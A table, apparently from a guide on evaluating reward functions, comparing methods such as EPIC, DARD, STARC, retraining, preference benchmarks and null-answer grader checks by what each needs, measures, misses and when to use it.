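| Scripted probes | A few behaviours with a known order | Whether total rewards follow that order | Any behaviour that nobody scripted | Before training, and after every change to the reward |
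| EPIC | A reference reward and a broad sample of transitions | Similarity to the reference, even if the environment changes | Faults outside the sample; effects of ending an episode, unless the end is a state | Comparing learning methods in a simulator |
| DARD | The same, plus a model of the environment | Similarity on transitions that are nearly or fully possible | Faults that appear only if the environment changes | When EPIC would rely on impossible transitions |
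| STARC | A reference reward and the ability to sample the environment | Agreement about the ranking of all policies | Small differences, when estimates are noisy | When regret in one environment matters most |
| Retraining | Several training runs and a way to judge the new policies | What agents learn from the reward | The cause of a failure; behaviour in other environments | Before other people reuse the reward |
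| Saliency maps and altered inputs | Access to the model and somebody to interpret the results | Which features change the reward | Whether the dependence affects training | After a failed probe, to find the cause |
| Preference benchmarks | Prompts with labelled answers | How often better answers score higher | Answers that appear only during training | Screening many language reward models |
| Null and reference answers | An empty or constant answer and several correct ones | Whether the grader credits nothing or rejects good work | Plausible wrong answers | Before using any grader, learned or programmed |
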